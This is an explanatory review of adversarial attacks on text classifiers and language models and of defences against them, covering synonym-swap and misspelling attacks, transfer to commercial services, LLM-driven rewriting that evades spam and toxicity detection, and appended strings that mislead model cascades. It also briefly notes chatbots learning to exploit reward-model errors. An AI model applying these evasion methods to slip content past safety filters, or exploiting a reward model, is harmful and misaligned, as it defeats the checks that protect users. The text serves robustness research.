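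### Does an unnatural text still expose an error?

One defence of the attacks is that a clumsy text can still reveal a classifier's mistake, as long as its correct label stays the same. The adjusted TextFooler changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT changed its label from negative to positive. The new sentence is slightly odd but obviously still negative, so BERT's new label was wrong.

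The human studies give considerable support to this argument for TextFooler on reviews. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as unaltered ones, although they found 61.5% of them suspicious. In the original test, TextFooler succeeded on 86.6% of the MR sentences that BERT had classified correctly. If 92% of those altered sentences kept their label, as Jin and colleagues' judges found for texts altered to fool an LSTM, then TextFooler exposed a real error on about 80% of the sentences. Under Morris and colleagues' stricter rules, the figure is 10.6%. The choice between these two standards explains much of the disagreement about how fragile BERT is.

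The right standard depends on what the error is meant to show. Hauser and colleagues argue that the attacks succeed mainly by "feeding poor data to the model", which never saw such odd sentences in training. That is a good reason not to treat the 80% as a measure of how BERT handles ordinary reviews, but a weaker reason to dismiss the attacks as a security problem, because an attacker doesn't have to write naturally.

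An attacker's aims may require the altered text to read naturally. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a phishing email has to convince its victim, and awkward wording could reveal the fraud. But an insult can offend despite bad grammar, and many spam messages are already badly written.

A changed prediction isn't evidence of a classifier error if readers would change the label too. People labelled reviews altered by BAE or CLARE barely better than chance, so a classifier that changed its answer may have labelled the altered review correctly.

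## Can training or mathematical guarantees make a classifier resist?

The most direct defence is to show a classifier altered texts while it is still learning. *Adversarial training* adds such texts to the training data with their original labels, which penalises the model for changing its answer. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, write the quantity to minimise as the average over all training texts of

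L(x, y) + α · L(A(x), y).

Here L is the loss, x a text, y its correct label and A(x) the version of x that an attack produces. The weight α sets how much the altered texts count, and Yoo and Qi set it to 1.

Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original text and 0.2 on the altered one. With the usual logarithmic loss, the losses are 0.11 and 1.61. The altered text accounts for 94% of the total, so the next training step mostly repairs the weakness the attack just exposed.

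### The attack papers' own trials

Several of the attack papers include a trial of this defence. The table converts their results to success rates.

| Attack | Texts | Altered texts used in training | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | AG's News | new ones at every training step | 98.2% | 69.3% |
| Genetic attack | IMDB | 1,000, made once | 97% | no improvement |
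| TextFooler | MR | made once from the training set | 86.6% | about 78% |
| BERT-Attack | MultiNLI | made once from the training set | 90.7% | 72.7% |

The last two rows come from after-attack accuracy, which rose from 11.5% to 18.7% for TextFooler and from 7.9% to 23.1% for BERT-Attack. The 78% figure assumes that BERT still classified 86.0% of unaltered MR sentences correctly after retraining. On SNLI, the same defence raised after-attack accuracy against TextFooler only from 4.0% to 8.3%. TextFooler also had to change 21.0% of words on MR, up from 16.7%, and BERT-Attack had to change 10.5%, up from 8.8%.

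Each of the four trials used the same attack for training and testing, and Yoo and Qi call it hardly surprising that a model improves against the attack it trained on. Each attack still fooled the retrained model on more than two thirds of the texts it had classified correctly.

Ebrahimi and colleagues' HotFlip trial is the most informative because it compared several kinds of training. Adding random letter changes at every step barely helped, leaving HotFlip's success rate at 95.6%. Perturbing the character vectors, without converting the result back into letters, lowered it to 87.4%. Training on real letter flips chosen by gradient lowered it to 69.3% and also reduced the model's error on unaltered news items from 8.27% to 7.65%.

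To save time, the researchers flipped 20% of the characters in each training text at once, using a single gradient computation. They tested against HotFlip's full beam search, a stronger attack, and attribute the remaining failures mainly to this difference in strength. They trained and tested only with flips, so the result doesn't cover insertions or deletions.

### Why a fixed batch of examples does less

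An altered text exploits a weakness of one particular model. Once the model has learned the right label for that text, the attacker can search again and find a different alteration, because each text has so many possible versions. Alzantot and colleagues retrained an LSTM with 1,000 reviews altered by the genetic attack in its training data. It classified nearly all of those reviews correctly, but it was no more resistant to new attacks on the test reviews.

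Generating new examples during training avoids this problem, because each new batch targets the model's current weaknesses. But the examples also have to be difficult for the model. Ebrahimi and colleagues' random letter changes were new at every step, yet they hardly helped. None of the four trials compared a fixed batch with a changing one while keeping everything else equal, so they can't show how much of HotFlip's larger gain came from renewing the examples.

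Morris and colleagues tested the fixed-batch method more carefully. From the 9,595 MR training sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 altered sentences and their stricter version of it produced 825. They added each set separately to the original data and trained BERT five times on each version, with different random settings. Neither set significantly changed BERT's resistance to attack. TextFooler's examples also slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences, possibly because some of their original labels were no longer correct.

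That contradicts the gain in the TextFooler paper. Morris and colleagues found that resistance varied considerably between training runs, and even between stages of the same run. They suggest that TextFooler's developers may have trained one model on each dataset and happened to see an improvement. The rise from 11.5% to 18.7% could well be chance variation of this kind. The rise for BERT-Attack is twice as large, but confirming it would also require repeated runs.

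### Making the attack cheap enough to repeat

TextFooler is too slow to run throughout training, so Yoo and Qi designed a faster attack called A2T ("Attacking to Training"). Like TextFooler, it takes synonyms from the counter-fitted vectors, but it saves time in two places.

A2T ranks words by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's vector and summing the absolute values of its entries. This takes a single forward and backward pass for the whole text and avoids deleting each word in turn. A2T also replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can use 9 GB of GPU memory, with a model that needs a tenth as much. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds. Changing only the ranking method reduced this to 8,760 seconds, and A2T took 5,988.

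Training starts with one ordinary pass through the data. Before each of three further passes, A2T attacks the current model until it has produced enough altered texts to equal 20% of the training set. Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews, so the three rounds produce 12,000 altered reviews in total. At the measured speeds, 12,000 attacks would take about 20 hours with A2T and 58 hours with TextFooler.

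Yoo and Qi tested the method on BERT and RoBERTa. Training with A2T reduced the A2T attack's success rate by up to 70%, and also reduced the success rate of a variant that takes its replacement words from a masked language model. Training with the variant also helped against A2T, but tended to lower accuracy on unaltered texts. In another test, a BERT model trained with A2T correctly classified more than 70% of the IMDB and Yelp texts that had fooled an ordinary BERT model. This is an easier test than a new attack, because the texts targeted the weaknesses of a different model.

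### When one word is enough

In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) noticed that many successful attacks on BERT change only one word. On MR, 49% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 66% of CLARE's did so. The same word often worked in many texts. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made the classifier label business news as technology news.

They measure this weakness one vocabulary word at a time. A word's flip capability, κ, is the share of correctly classified texts whose predicted label can change when that word replaces another word in the text. The classifier's robustness, ρ, is 1 minus the average κ over the whole vocabulary. For example, if a vocabulary has three words that can change the labels of 50%, 25% and 0% of texts, the average κ is 25% and ρ is 75%.

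Computing κ exactly means trying every word at every position in every text, which took 197 hours on one graphics processor for AG's News. A faster method uses a gradient estimate like HotFlip's to try the most promising substitutions first, and stops after a long run of failures. It can miss successful substitutions, so it gives an upper limit on ρ. For BERT, the exact values of ρ were 90.9% on AG's News and 83.8% on MR. Each of the about 30 most damaging words, 0.1% of the vocabulary, could change the label of at least 38.7% of AG's News items and 49.4% of MR sentences.

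These figures overstate the fault because κ doesn't account for whether a substitution changes the text's meaning. If "terrible" replaces "wonderful" in a short review, the label should change. A ρ of 100% is therefore undesirable, since a classifier with that score would never change its label in response to such a substitution.

The same doubt applies to the defence, SP-Defense. In half of each training batch, it replaces one word per text with the most damaging word, as judged by the gradient estimate, and keeps the original label. The other half mixes unaltered texts with texts containing a random word or a word typical of another label. Some of these examples must train the model to ignore words that matter to the correct label.

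The researchers tested it with their own attack, SP-Attack, which tries the 50 words with the highest κ at every position and requires a sentence similarity score above 0.8. These are its success rates against BERT:

| Training | AG's News | MR | SST | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.7% | 93.5% | 82.1% | 92.1% |
| Random word changes | 66.2% | 84.2% | 77.9% | 89.2% |
| A2T | 62.7% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 87.3% |
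| SP-Defense | 33.7% | 61.8% | 68.8% | 64.4% |

SP-Defense changed BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts by at most 1.3 percentage points. On SST, it was hardly better than A2T. With DistilBERT on MR, it made almost no difference to the attack's success rate (73.4% compared with 73.2%), while A2T raised that rate to 88.8%.

### Does resistance to one attack carry over to others?

Tamber and colleagues trained models that score texts instead of labelling them: retrievers, reward models, and rerankers, which sort the passages a retriever has found. An attack on a reward model succeeds if it makes a bad answer outscore a good one. During training, the researchers added a penalty whenever an altered text scored higher than its original.

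The table shows how often four attacks succeeded against a reward model after different kinds of training, with the average number of edits in brackets. The "simple edits" attack tries random changes, such as typos and swapped words, and keeps the most effective. The attack in the last column inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer, and any rise in the answer's score counts as a success.

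| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip | Masked language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted text | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

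Training against HotFlip helped a good deal against simple edits but did little against inserted sentences or swaps proposed by a masked language model. For rerankers, training on simple edits slightly raised the success rate of sentence insertion, from 21.1% to 23.0%. The combined training, which also included perturbed word vectors, gave the broadest protection.

The success rates are high partly because the attacks could run for 512 rounds and test 256 candidates in each. Tamber and colleagues chose this limit because smaller ones made the models look more robust than they were. The number of edits is therefore the better measure of robustness here, and the combined training raised that number for all three editing attacks.

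Although these models aren't classifiers, the result is relevant to the trials above, most of which tested a defence only against word swaps. Hardening a reward model is also useful in practice, because a chatbot trained to earn high scores from a reward model can learn to exploit the model's errors. In one comparison, a language model acting as judge preferred answers from a chatbot trained with a hardened reward model 46.1% of the time and answers from one trained with an ordinary reward model 39.9% of the time.

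### A guarantee for every combination

*Certified robustness* replaces the search for a fooling text with a proof that no allowed substitution can change the label of a given text.

The proof is easy for a model that adds up a score for each word and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. Suppose a text has three words, and each has one permitted synonym:

| Position | Score of the original word | Score of the synonym | Lower score |
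|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The worst case takes the lower score at each position, for a total of 0.7 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.9. This is above zero, so the classifier labels all eight combinations "positive". For a text with 20 words and nine options for each, the same proof requires comparing 180 scores instead of testing 9²⁰ combinations.

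A neural network doesn't just add up word scores, so the proof needs another step. Yoo and Qi credit two 2019 papers, one by Jia and colleagues and one by Huang and colleagues, with using *interval bound propagation* for this. For each word position, the method finds the lowest and highest values of each vector coordinate across all permitted words. It then uses those ranges to calculate the lowest and highest values each layer could produce. The method certifies the text if the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case at the last layer.

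The ranges also cover vectors that don't belong to any word. Suppose a word and its synonym have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the network adds the two coordinates and subtracts 0.5. Both words give 0.5, so swapping them can't change the label. But the ranges run from 0 to 1 in each coordinate and therefore include (0, 0), which gives −0.5 and would change the label, so the method can't certify this text.

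This slack grows from layer to layer, so an ordinary network would rarely get a useful certificate. Researchers therefore train the network to minimise the loss in the worst case that the ranges allow, which encourages it to keep them narrow. The restriction costs accuracy. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, report these figures for IMDB and for Yahoo! Answers, a collection of texts on ten topics:

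| Model and training | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB, strongest attack | Yahoo, unaltered | Yahoo, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 72.6% | 4.9% |
| Convolutional network, interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 63.1% | 54.8% |
| LSTM, ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% | 74.7% | 6.5% |
| LSTM, interval bounds | 77.6% | 67.5% | 54.3% | 47.0% |

The strongest attack is whichever of PWWS, the genetic attack and particle swarm optimisation did the most damage. Interval training made both networks far more resistant, but lowered their accuracy on unaltered texts by 8 to 20 percentage points.

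The attack columns show accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy under the permitted substitutions, because a better search could lower it. Certified accuracy is instead a lower bound, since it counts only texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no permitted substitution changes the label.

### Taking a vote over random versions

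*Randomised smoothing* gives a certificate without tracing ranges through the network. SAFER, a method from 2020, applies it to word substitution. It creates many versions of a text by replacing words with random synonyms, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. SAFER needs only the classifier's outputs, so it can be used with large models such as BERT.

The guarantee comes from the overlap between synonym lists. Suppose the lists for "film" and "movie" are equally long and share 90% of their words. If an attacker replaces "film" with "movie", 90% of the random versions of the new text can be paired with identical versions of the old one, so the share of votes for any label can change by at most 10 percentage points.

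If the attacker changes three words and each pair of lists overlaps by 90%, all three draws match with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The vote can then shift by at most 27.1 points. A text with at least 80% of the votes for "positive" would keep at least 52.9%, so its label is safe. With four changed words, the guaranteed share falls to 45.6%, which is too low to guarantee the label.

The classifier can't process every possible version, so it has to estimate the 80% from a sample. The guarantee therefore holds only with a stated probability, such as 99%, and each text needs many runs of the classifier instead of one.

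### Limiting how sharply the output can change

Bouri and colleagues train networks whose output changes slowly when the word vectors change. An earlier method by two of them, the *growth bound matrix*, computes a limit M on the slope of the output in each coordinate and adds the limits to the training loss. S-GBT, the *smooth growth bound tensor*, also limits the curvature, which is how fast the slope itself changes. If an attack moves the coordinates by δ, the paper proves that an output F satisfies

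F(x') ≥ F(x) − Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| − ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|,

where T contains the limits on curvature.

Suppose there is one coordinate, with F(x) = 2.0, M = 1.5, T = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. The formula guarantees an output of at least 2.0 − 0.75 − 0.10 = 1.15. But M limits the slope everywhere, so the first-order term alone guarantees 1.25. As written, the curvature term weakens the guarantee, although Bouri and colleagues say S-GBT gives tighter certificates. Curvature would help if the formula used the slope at the original text instead of M. If that slope were 0.4, the guarantee would be 2.0 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 1.70. Any benefit of S-GBT must therefore come from training a smoother network, not from this inequality.

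The main result is a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, compared with 67.3% for the earlier method. The 90.7% is accuracy under the particle swarm attack, not the share of texts with proven robustness, and it covers only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The S-GBT network classified only 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly, so it would classify about 57% of all texts (0.633 × 0.907) correctly under the attack.

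The comparison may not be fair either. S-GBT's accuracy under attack is higher than its accuracy on unaltered texts in 10 of 12 tests, which is possible only because the measure leaves out texts the model misclassified from the start. The five other defences are never more accurate under attack than on unaltered texts. If their figures are shares of all texts, the earlier method's 67.3% is better than S-GBT's 57%.

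S-GBT also doesn't suit every network. Bouri and colleagues derived it only for LSTMs and convolutional networks, not for BERT. They note that curvature is zero almost everywhere in convolutional networks with a common type of activation function, so the method has nothing to reduce there.

### Substitutions outside the list

A certificate covers only the substitutions on its list. In the three-word example, suppose the attacker finds an unlisted synonym for the third word, with a score of −0.7. The worst case becomes 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the label changes even though the proof was correct. The certificate also doesn't cover misspellings or inserted words unless the researchers include them. Bouri and colleagues note that many certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, which is often unrealistic.

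A longer list of allowed substitutions isn't always better. If "bad" can replace "good", a certified classifier must give "a good film" and "a bad film" the same label, and one of those labels is wrong. A longer list also makes the worst case worse, so fewer texts get a certificate.

### Detecting altered texts

A service can also leave its classifier unchanged and look for texts that someone has altered. RTD-Guard, the ELECTRA-based detector that Zhu and colleagues published in 2026, does this without further training. It hides the five most suspicious tokens and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its original prediction changes by more than 30 percentage points.

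In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. This changed the classifier's label from Science/Technology to World, with 54% confidence. With the suspicious tokens hidden, the classifier gave Science/Technology 96%, so its confidence in World fell to at most 4%. The square of that drop is at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

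Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on AG's News, IMDB and Yelp texts altered by TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, and Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered texts, it caught between 96.3% and 100% of the altered ones in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack. It needs only two queries to the classifier, and it processed 2,444 news items in 35 seconds.

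A false alarm rate of 10% would be a problem for a service that is rarely attacked. If 100 of 100,000 texts were altered, the detector would catch about 98 of them but also flag 9,990 ordinary texts, so only about 1% of the flagged texts would be attacks.

Zhu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. The attacks in their study targeted only the classifier and did not try to avoid words that ELECTRA would flag. ELECTRA is publicly available, so an attacker could run it on every candidate and discard those it flags. This would leave fewer words to choose from and might lower the success rate, but the size of any drop can't be estimated from the published detection rates. Pruthi and colleagues ran a more demanding test in this respect by attacking a spelling corrector and a classifier jointly.

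## Do the attacks work on other models, including large language models?

BERT-large correctly classified 86% of the IMDB reviews that BERT-Attack had altered to fool the smaller BERT model. When Li, Ma and colleagues ran the attack on BERT-large itself, accuracy fell to 12.4%, and the attack worked just as well as it had on the smaller model. A model that correctly classifies texts altered to fool another model may therefore still be easy to attack directly.

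### Synonym swaps on a second model

Jin and colleagues took texts that had fooled one model in TextFooler attacks and tested them on other models. Li, Ma and colleagues did much the same with BERT-Attack. The table shows some of the results alongside each tested model's usual accuracy.

| Attack | Dataset | Made for | Tested on | Usual accuracy | Accuracy on altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
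| TextFooler | IMDB | Convolutional network | BERT | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| TextFooler | IMDB | LSTM | BERT | 90.9% | 87.9% |
| TextFooler | IMDB | LSTM | Convolutional network | 89.2% | 74.9% |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | BERT | LSTM | 89.8% | 78% |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | BERT-large | BERT | 90.9% | 71% |
| TextFooler | SNLI | ESIM | BERT | 89.4% | 59.3% |
| TextFooler | SNLI | BERT | ESIM | 86.5% | 54.6% |
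| BERT-Attack | MultiNLI | BERT | BERT-large | 86.4% | 43% |

On film reviews, texts altered to fool the older networks hardly affected BERT. Transfer was much stronger on sentence pairs, but some of it may not reflect errors by the second model. If an alteration changes the correct label, as replacing "kid" with "girl" can, every good model should change its answer, but the test counts each change as a successful transfer.

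Jin and colleagues also conclude that texts altered to fool BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best, but their figures support this in only one of the four possible comparisons. In one of the other three, the convolutional network correctly classified 84.1% of the IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT but only 74.9% of those altered to fool the LSTM, so the LSTM reviews transferred better.

### Why some misspellings transfer better

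DeepWordBug's misspellings transferred far better when Gao and colleagues tested them on four word-level LSTMs. The models read text in one direction or both, and their word vectors started out either random or pretrained. Texts altered to fool one model lowered the accuracy of the others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%.

A simple example shows why this could happen. Suppose two sentiment models add up word scores and label a review positive if the total is above zero. Both have learned that "terrible" is bad, but they disagree about the rarer word "horrific":

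| Word | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| terrible | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| horrific | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| any unknown word | 0 | 0 |

If the rest of the review adds 1.0, both models label it negative. Replacing "terrible" with "horrific" raises model A's total to 0.7 and changes its label because of a quirk in that model, but model B's total is still −0.7. Misspelling the word as "terribel" raises both totals to 1.0 and changes both labels, because both models lose the evidence from "terrible".

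Misspellings can't fully explain why DeepWordBug's altered texts fool other models, because DeepWordBug also keeps editing after the label has changed. TextFooler stops at that point, which may leave the text only just across the first model's decision boundary. TextBugger helps separate the effect of misspellings from that of extra edits, because it also stops early but four of its five kinds of edit are misspellings. Li and colleagues took IMDB reviews that TextBugger had altered to fool one model and tested them on another, using logistic regression, a convolutional network and an LSTM. Only 14.5% to 28.9% fooled the second model, so much of DeepWordBug's transfer probably comes from the number of edits.

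### From a home computer to a commercial service

An attacker who can make only a few queries to a target model can prepare altered texts on a local model and submit only the finished versions. Li and colleagues tried this with TextBugger on services from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, and on Facebook's fastText. The attacks succeeded on 14.5% to 31.4% of IMDB reviews and 16.5% to 39.5% of the shorter MR reviews. Direct TextBugger attacks on the same five targets succeeded on 70% to 100% of IMDB reviews.

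Even the lower rates may exaggerate the effect. Amazon's service misclassified 24.7% of unaltered IMDB reviews, and the transferred texts had a success rate of 19.0% to 25.1% against it. If those rates include reviews that the service would have misclassified anyway, the alterations may have had no effect. The results for Microsoft's service are better evidence of transfer, since it misclassified 10.4% of unaltered reviews but 24.8% to 31.4% of the transferred ones.

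For toxic comments, the rates against five systems ranged from 23.1% to 54.3%. The highest rate came from submitting texts made to fool a logistic regression model to ParallelDots, a service that already misclassified 27.6% of unaltered comments.

### What makes two models share a weakness

The tests above changed several things at once. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared 63 models more systematically. They attacked each model with PWWS and a version of the genetic attack, using WordNet synonyms for both, and gave 500 successful texts to every other model. These are the average shares of AG's News texts altered by PWWS that fooled the second model:

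| Made for | Tested on LSTM | Tested on convolutional network | Tested on BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional network | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

The BERT family here consists of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a version of BERT that reuses parameters between layers. Texts made to attack this family fooled LSTMs almost twice as often as texts made to attack LSTMs fooled this family. Yuan and colleagues found that the BERT models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few of them has less effect.

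To find out which differences between models affect transfer most, the researchers first trained each model twice from different random starting points and measured transfer between the two copies as a baseline. They then changed one feature at a time. With PWWS on AG's News, changing how the model splits text into tokens shifted the transfer rate by 28.6 percentage points from the baseline. Changing the architecture shifted it by 19.7 points, the source of the word vectors by 8.5, and the number of layers by 6.6. The order was the same for the genetic attack, but the largest shift was only 3.0 points, so the size of these effects depends heavily on the attack.

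An attacker can improve transfer by fooling several models at once. Yuan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to choose a small group of models, averaged their outputs, and attacked the average. The resulting texts transferred better than those made for a single model. The researchers then derived general replacement rules from these texts, and some texts altered with the rules fooled all 63 models. In one of them, a story about job cuts, "Nortel Networks" became "Nortel Web" and "executives" became "administrators".

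All 63 models learned from the same news items, in which "Web" probably appears mostly in technology stories. Transfer of this kind suggests a bias in the training data, which a new architecture alone wouldn't remove. But "Nortel Web" is the wrong name for the company, so the rules don't reliably preserve the facts.

### A fixed test set for newer models

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark, AdvGLUE, from attack texts that transfer between models. It covers five tasks, including sentiment classification and judging sentence pairs, from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They ran TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack and other methods on BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models. They kept a text only if it fooled all three targets, and discarded it if a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of its words. Five people then labelled each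 remaining text, which was kept only if at least four chose the original label.

About 10% of the altered texts passed every check. Automatic checks for transfer and for the number of changed words removed 60% to 80% of the texts before anyone read them. People then rejected 50% to 70% of the rest, or 10 to 28 of every 100 altered texts. The automatic checks therefore account for most of the losses, although the paper's abstract attributes the losses to changed meanings and confused readers.

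The final test set contains 4,978 items, including some written by people. The table gives each model's average score on ordinary GLUE and its accuracy on three groups of altered texts:

| Model | Ordinary GLUE | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.8% | 42.0% | 32.0% | 45.2% |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.2% | 43.1% | 45.1% | 48.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4% | 56.5% | 57.2% | 60.5% |
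| T5-large | 90.4% | 60.0% | 67.9% | 64.6% |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.7% | 65.1% | 74.9% | 68.0% |

ELECTRA had the best score of these models on unaltered text but was among the worst on altered text, so accuracy on unaltered text does not reliably predict robustness. Across the whole benchmark, ELECTRA averaged 41.7%, compared with 60.9% for DeBERTa, the highest average of any model tested.

The selection puts BERT and RoBERTa at a disadvantage, because every automatically altered word-level text had already fooled models of those two kinds. The scores also aren't ordinary transfer rates, because the researchers discarded the texts that didn't transfer. And because the texts are fixed, a high score doesn't show that a model would resist a new attack.

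### Altering the instruction instead of the text

A large language model can classify a text without further training if its prompt includes an instruction such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative". *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the older attacks to that instruction and left the review unchanged. This simulates a developer who makes typos or words the task oddly. The results don't measure how easily a spammer could get a message past the classifier, because a spammer usually controls only the message.

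The researchers measured the relative fall in accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 45% counts as 50%. These are the averages over seven attacks, which included TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, and also methods that add irrelevant text or imitate non-native English:

| Model | SST film reviews | MultiNLI sentence pairs | Duplicate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large (0.8 billion parameters) | 4% | 8% | 9% |
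| Flan-UL2 (20 billion) | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 83% | 67% | 51% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 24% | 32% | 59% |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 13% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 24% | −3% | 16% |

The negative figure means that GPT-4 did slightly better with the altered instructions. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-4 with the prompts they had made for ChatGPT instead of attacking it directly. GPT-4's figures therefore measure how well those attacks transfer, while the other models' figures measure direct attacks. Despite this advantage, GPT-4 lost more accuracy than ChatGPT on film reviews, although the paper describes GPT-4 as more robust on all tasks.

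Across the models, the attacks lowered scores on SST by an average of 31% when the prompt only described the task and 22% when it also included three solved examples.

Misspellings also lost the advantage they had among LSTMs. Across all the tasks in the study, instructions altered to fool Flan-T5-large lowered ChatGPT's performance by 18% with BERT-Attack, 11% with TextFooler, 4% with TextBugger and 0% with DeepWordBug. Like BERT, these models split misspelled words into fragments instead of treating them all as unknown.

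### Do larger models resist better?

BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as the smaller BERT model and classified unaltered reviews more accurately, but BERT-Attack fooled it almost as often. Li, Ma and colleagues' figures imply that the attack succeeded on 87.4% of the IMDB reviews that BERT-large had classified correctly, compared with 87.5% for the smaller model. On Yelp, the rates were 91.6% for BERT-large and 94.7% for the smaller model.

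Zhu, Wang and colleagues compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that altered instructions usually affected the larger ones less. But Flan-T5-large lost far less accuracy than two models about 16 times its size. The researchers suggest that its training on many labelled tasks may explain this. Size seems to help somewhat within one family of models, but nothing in these comparisons suggests that scale alone would remove the weakness.

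### Rewriting texts to fool GPT-4o and Llama 3

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) attacked the text that GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024, were classifying. The models worked from an instruction, without task-specific training, to detect spam, hateful or offensive speech, toxic comments and fake news.

They first tried PromptAttack, in which a language model adds typos, replaces words with synonyms or paraphrases the text according to fixed instructions. It succeeded on at most 1.15% of texts. Their own attack, Dynamic Deceptor, uses language models in several roles. One explains why the target gave a text its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth checks that the meaning is still similar. If the new version fails, the attack tries again with feedback, for up to eight rounds. Dynamic Deceptor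 is a hard-label attack, meaning that it needs only the target's label.

The table shows the success rates of Dynamic Deceptor, first with each model rewriting texts to fool itself and then with GPT-4o rewriting texts to fool Llama 3. LIAR is a collection of short statements that the researchers used for fake news detection.

| Dataset | Llama 3 against itself | GPT-4o against itself | GPT-4o against Llama 3 |
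|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 63.5% | 51.5% | 53.1% |
| Second spam collection | 61.3% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Hateful or offensive speech | 98.9% | 96.8% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| LIAR | 100.0% | 65.5% | 60.9% |

In the third column, GPT-4o rewrote the texts for both models and fooled Llama 3 about as often as itself, or less often. This suggests that GPT-4o is no more robust than Llama 3, although it looks more robust in the first two columns. The difference probably comes from how each model rewrites texts and judges similarity. The researchers found GPT-4o's similarity scores more reliable, and in a simpler version of the attack, Llama 3 gave high scores to texts that kept only fragments of the original.

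Many of these successes may not be classification errors. Sultana and colleagues report that the rewritten hateful and toxic comments often seemed less aggressive. The rewritten spam often had placeholders instead of links and phone numbers, and some of the false statements had invented scenarios added. If a rewrite removes the abuse from a comment, "not toxic" is the correct label. The success rates are therefore best read as upper limits on how often the models made a mistake.

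The same problem affects the transfer test. Between 68% and 100% of the successful rewrites also succeeded against smaller, specialised classifiers, far higher rates than for single-word swaps. One possible reason is that rewriting a whole text removes many of the cues that classifiers share, but rewrites that had become harmless would transfer just as well.

PromptAttack's near-total failure doesn't show that GPT-4o would resist TextFooler or BERT-Attack. PromptAttack doesn't rank words by their effect on the target or test hundreds of replacements, and choosing the right word made a large difference against BERT. Sultana and colleagues point out that the early word-level attacks need confidence scores, which modern language models don't provide. But the hard-label genetic attack of 2020 doesn't need them, so a researcher could run it on GPT-4o. Newer models also need separate tests, because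 they may differ from these two in their training and their ability to recognise a disguised text.

### When a small model answers first

A service built on a powerful language model may still expose a weaker one to attack. To save money, some services use a *cascade*, in which a cheap model answers first and a decision module either accepts its answer or passes the text to a stronger model. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attack the cheap model and the decision module together. They add text to the end of the input, optimising one part to mislead the cheap model and the other to influence the decision module. If the module accepts the wrong answer, the text never reaches the stronger model, so that model's robustness can't prevent the error.

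The attacker can also do the opposite and make the module forward easy texts, which raises the cost of running the service. Across nine datasets, 12 language-model architectures and 33 cascades, the largest drop in accuracy was 84.6% and the largest increase in normalised token cost was 148.9%.

The added string is a different kind of change from a synonym swap or a typo, and it doesn't have to look like part of the original message. The study therefore doesn't show how well TextFooler or DeepWordBug would work on a cascade. But if the first model in the cascade is a fine-tuned BERT classifier, these older methods may work, provided that the decision module accepts that model's wrong answer.
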